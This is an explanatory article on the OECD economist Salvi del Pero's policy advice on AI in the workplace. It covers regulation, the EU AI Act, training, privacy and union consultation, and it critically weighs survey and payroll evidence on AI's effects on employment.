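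## What has she said governments should do about AI at work?

Since 2023, Salvi del Pero and her co-authors have advised governments to apply existing laws to AI at work, add binding rules where AI can do the most harm, and use voluntary guidelines alongside both. Over the same period, her job has expanded from the ethics of AI in the workplace to the governance of AI across the labour market. It also includes global relations, which at the OECD means work with non-member countries.

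Salvi del Pero gave her title as Senior Counsellor in *The impact of AI on the labour market* (2026), her slides for a conference in Athens on 17 March. Two weeks later Scarpetta, the director she advised, became chief economist. The OECD's job advertisement for his old post, *Director* (2026), set a deadline of 8 May for applications, and Mark Pearson was acting director in August. There is no known announcement of a permanent director, or any later record of her own post.

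### Starting from existing law

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, the 2023 edition of the OECD's yearly employment report, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen based their advice on the point that employers remain bound by the law when they hand a decision to software. Every OECD country has data protection laws. Safety rules often require employers to make sure in advance that the tools they provide, including those that use AI, won't harm anyone. Courts have also applied discrimination law to algorithms, as in the Deliveroo case in Bologna.

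In 2013 a New Zealand court overturned a dismissal partly because the employer had relied on a computerised psychometric test that it could not explain. An employment law from 2000 gave workers a chance to comment before such a decision, which they could not usefully do without knowing what their scores meant. The court didn't need a law on AI to reach this result, and it was unclear whether the test used AI.

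Such cases are rare, however. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen pointed out that workers may struggle to bring a case when employers don't disclose their use of AI or developers keep the algorithm secret, problems also described in the 2022 paper. Much of the harm may therefore go unchallenged in countries that rely on individuals to sue.

Compensation for harm caused by AI is also hard to get. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the other side did something wrong and that this caused the harm. Proving the cause may be impossible if nobody can fully explain how an AI system reached its result. In 2022 the European Commission proposed that courts be allowed to presume the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen described this as a way to ease the burden on victims, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

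### Guidelines, laws and risk

Salvi del Pero and Verhagen recommended that governments coordinate legislation with "soft law", meaning guidelines, standards and codes of conduct that are not legally binding, because each has drawbacks on its own. In 2023 most OECD countries' measures on AI were soft law. The British government, for example, published five principles and asked existing regulators to work out what they meant for each industry. Governments can introduce and change soft law more easily than legislation, and can use it to explain legislation that employers find too complex. But a worker has no remedy if an employer ignores a voluntary code. Parliaments debate legislation and courts can enforce it, but the technology may have moved on by the time it takes effect.

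Guidelines are also easy to withdraw, and draft laws can fail. *Gli interventi pubblici per governare gli impatti dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Salvi del Pero and Scarpetta, 2025), a chapter in an Italian book on AI and the labour market, cited the US labour department's principles for using AI at work. The department wrote them in response to an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A Canadian bill that Salvi del Pero and Verhagen had cited for its "plain language" explanations of automated decisions lapsed the same month, when Parliament was prorogued.

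The two authors favoured rules that depend on risk, so that harmless uses of AI would be spared heavy regulation. Their main example was the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. It classed software as "high risk" if it was used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers, or to assign them tasks. Such systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The authors wanted governments to review the list of risky uses regularly. They also supported "sandboxes", in which developers test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

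The Act became law in 2024. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta explained that the producer of a high-risk system must check that it complies before selling it, and that an employer must use it according to the instructions. Since February 2025 the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

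Salvi del Pero and Verhagen argued that regulation need not slow the spread of AI, because firms may be more willing to adopt it when the rules are clear. In a European survey, firms that did not use AI named liability for damage and lack of money as obstacles equally often, and more often than anything else. This only partly supports the argument, because clear rules would reassure a firm that doesn't know whether it would be liable but could deter one that learns it would be. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen also recognised that conflicting rules in different countries would raise costs, especially for small firms.

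### Training, privacy and consultation

The Italian chapter covers in more detail what governments could do besides regulating. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta first wrote that countries that don't invest in AI give up a chance to make work safer and less tedious, and to ease labour shortages as populations age. They then listed possible responses to each risk.

She and her co-author thought governments were teaching too narrow a set of skills. Existing programmes concentrated on digital skills or on building AI systems, and few covered communication, creativity, critical thinking or teamwork, which complement AI. According to her Athens slides, only 1 per cent of jobs require advanced AI skills, but most programmes focus on them. She and her co-author wanted more flexible courses, especially for low-skilled workers, older workers and staff of small firms, who tend to have weaker digital skills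 and get less training.

On privacy, they wanted employers to collect workers' data only for legitimate purposes and to tell workers what they collect and why. Workers should be able, through their union, to correct or delete sensitive information or limit its use. Involving unions partly solves the consent problem that she and her co-authors had described in 2022, since a union can object without exposing one employee to retaliation.

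Unions can only do this where they exist, and according to the chapter, membership and collective agreement coverage are falling in most OECD countries. AI may weaken unions further if employers use it to track workers' contacts with one another. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta called for support for unions and employers' associations in industries where they are weak but AI is common, and wanted workers' representatives to learn enough about AI to negotiate over it.

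Their evidence for consultation is that AI tends to have better effects in firms that consult their workers. This claim is based on OECD surveys. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023), the main report on those surveys, found that both training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. This doesn't prove that consultation improves outcomes, because managers who ask their staff about new technology may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain the results.

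### When a person only signs off

The 2022 paper gave reasons to doubt that human approval is a real check on AI. In 2023, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen noted that the term "human in the loop" had no fixed legal meaning, and that the AI Act left the reviewer's exact role to later technical standards. Salvi del Pero and Scarpetta later warned that reviewers may accept recommendations "a scatola chiusa", an Italian phrase for buying something without opening the box, because the recommendations are hard to understand or there is too much to examine.

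Rules on algorithmic management also have a large gap. The EU's directive on platform work gives people rights to information about automated decisions only if they work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing apps. In an OECD survey of managers cited in the Athens slides, 90 per cent in the United States said their firm provided at least one tool for algorithmic management. The figure was between 76 and 81 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures don't show how many workers are managed by software or how closely.

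The Italian chapter also overstates how much law exists by listing the US Algorithmic Accountability Act among rules that countries have introduced. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen had correctly described it as a bill, which would have required large companies to assess the effects of automated decisions before and after introducing them.

Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta reported that the OECD was drafting a recommendation on AI in the labour market. The recommendation would bring her work closer to the standards and safeguards that the OECD named as its aim in 2021. It would also be soft law, because OECD recommendations are not legally binding.

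### The surveys behind the advice

Much of the evidence comes from two surveys that the OECD commissioned in January and February 2022. A polling company telephoned managers at 2,053 firms with at least 20 employees, and 5,334 workers answered questions online. The firms and workers were all in manufacturing or finance, in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

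Four in five workers said AI had improved their performance, and three in five said it had made their work more enjoyable. But three in five feared losing their job to AI within ten years, and two in five expected it to lower wages in their industry. Among workers whose employers collected data on them as part of using AI, 57 per cent worried about their privacy.

Salvi del Pero, Green and Verhagen used the surveys to examine how AI changes work for people who keep their jobs in *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness*, another chapter of the OECD's 2023 employment report. They found that AI had taken over more tedious tasks than it had created, and had hardly affected the wages of most workers who used it. Most workers said it gave them more control over the order of their tasks, but one in five said it gave them less. That share was higher among people managed by software.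 Managers and graduates reported greater gains in job satisfaction and health than others.

These results are probably too favourable. The surveys covered only people who were still employed after their firm had adopted AI, so they missed anyone who had lost a job because of it. The workers came from online panels, which paid members to take part and were closed to people without internet access. The OECD recruited these workers separately from the surveyed firms, although Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta described them as employees of those firms. Researchers therefore cannot compare workers with their own employers, as they can with the Nepal survey.

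It also predates ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The firms mostly used AI for tasks such as detecting fraud, analysing data and maintaining machinery. Salvi del Pero, Green and Verhagen acknowledged that new research was needed to show whether the findings held for large language models and in other industries.

### What does the 27 per cent mean?

About 27 per cent of employment in OECD countries is in the occupations at highest risk of automation, according to the OECD's 2024 policy paper *Using AI in the workplace*. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta repeated the figure, which is not a forecast that those jobs will disappear.

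The estimate is based on experts' views about which skills and abilities technology could replace. An occupation that relies heavily on those skills counts as high-risk, and everyone who works in it is included in the 27 per cent, even if technology takes over only some of their tasks and nobody loses a job. The figure covers other kinds of automation as well as AI. It uses employment data from 2019, so it doesn't reflect what has happened since generative AI arrived.

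Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta distinguished exposure to AI from the risk of automation. Highly skilled occupations are the most exposed to AI, because it can now do many of their non-routine mental tasks, but less skilled occupations remain at greater risk of automation. The 27 per cent therefore does not consist mainly of the office professionals who often feature in discussions of AI.

A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) cited the OECD in a draft resolution on AI that it adopted on 8 September. The draft describes AI's effect on employment as hard to assess and probably mixed.

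### Has AI been good for jobs?

In Athens, Salvi del Pero showed a slide titled "So far, AI had a positive impact on jobs", but the employment figures on it don't support that. In an OECD survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024, 83 per cent of those using generative AI reported no effect on employment, 9 per cent a decrease and 6 per cent an increase. The OECD's summary confirms that more firms reported a decrease than an increase, but it describes these as changes in the need for staff, which can fall before a firm dismisses anyone.

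The heading makes more sense if "jobs" means the quality of work. The same slide shows that AI improved performance in 80 per cent of cases and health and safety in 56 per cent, based on the older surveys of manufacturing and finance. The slide describes the 80 per cent as a share of firms, but the figure matches the four in five workers reported in the OECD's other publications.

Other surveys of employers have also found little effect on the number of jobs. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the past three years. In *AI and Employment* (2026), Tabarrok reported US Census Bureau figures for the winter of 2025–26, when 95.7 per cent of businesses saw no change in employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent saw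 an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease.

Payroll records from Denmark are less reassuring. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed their staff numbers month by month. Because these firms were larger than others to begin with, the researchers compared each firm with its own earlier employment trend, then measured how much further adopters fell behind their trend than non-adopters did. The gap was 6 per cent after two years and 11 per cent by late 2025. It came entirely from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which had hired less rather than dismissed people.

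This may explain why surveys find so little, since a manager who never advertises a post may not think of it as a job lost to AI. The Danish method accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for other changes that coincided with adopting AI, such as a new strategy to cut costs. The effect was also too small to show in Denmark's total employment.

The newest OECD evidence is from surveys in 2026, four years after the first ones. *The employment impact of AI*, which the OECD published in December, found no widespread job losses to AI across 14 countries, but a greater risk for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and staff of large employers. The finding about large employers is hard to reconcile with the Danish results, where only smaller firms fell behind.

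More than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries took part, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Over the past year, 39 per cent of employers that used AI had taken on more staff and 11 per cent had cut staff, as had 12 per cent of employers that didn't use AI. AI didn't necessarily cause the growth, because firms that are already expanding may be more likely to invest in it. Of the firms that linked cuts to AI, 38 per cent had only frozen hiring, 28 per cent had only dismissed people and 31 per cent had done both.

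Of those firms, 47 per cent said that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. But AI may explain little of young people's wider difficulties in finding work. In August the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) pointed out that these difficulties had begun before large language models became common, and that its evidence did not show that AI had caused them.

If AI lowers employment mainly by reducing hiring, some of Salvi del Pero's advice won't reach the people who need it most. Employers can train and consult only the workers they have, and someone who was never hired has no workplace representative. In the Italian chapter, only the advice on public employment services would reach these people. She and Scarpetta thought those services could use AI to tailor their help to each jobseeker.
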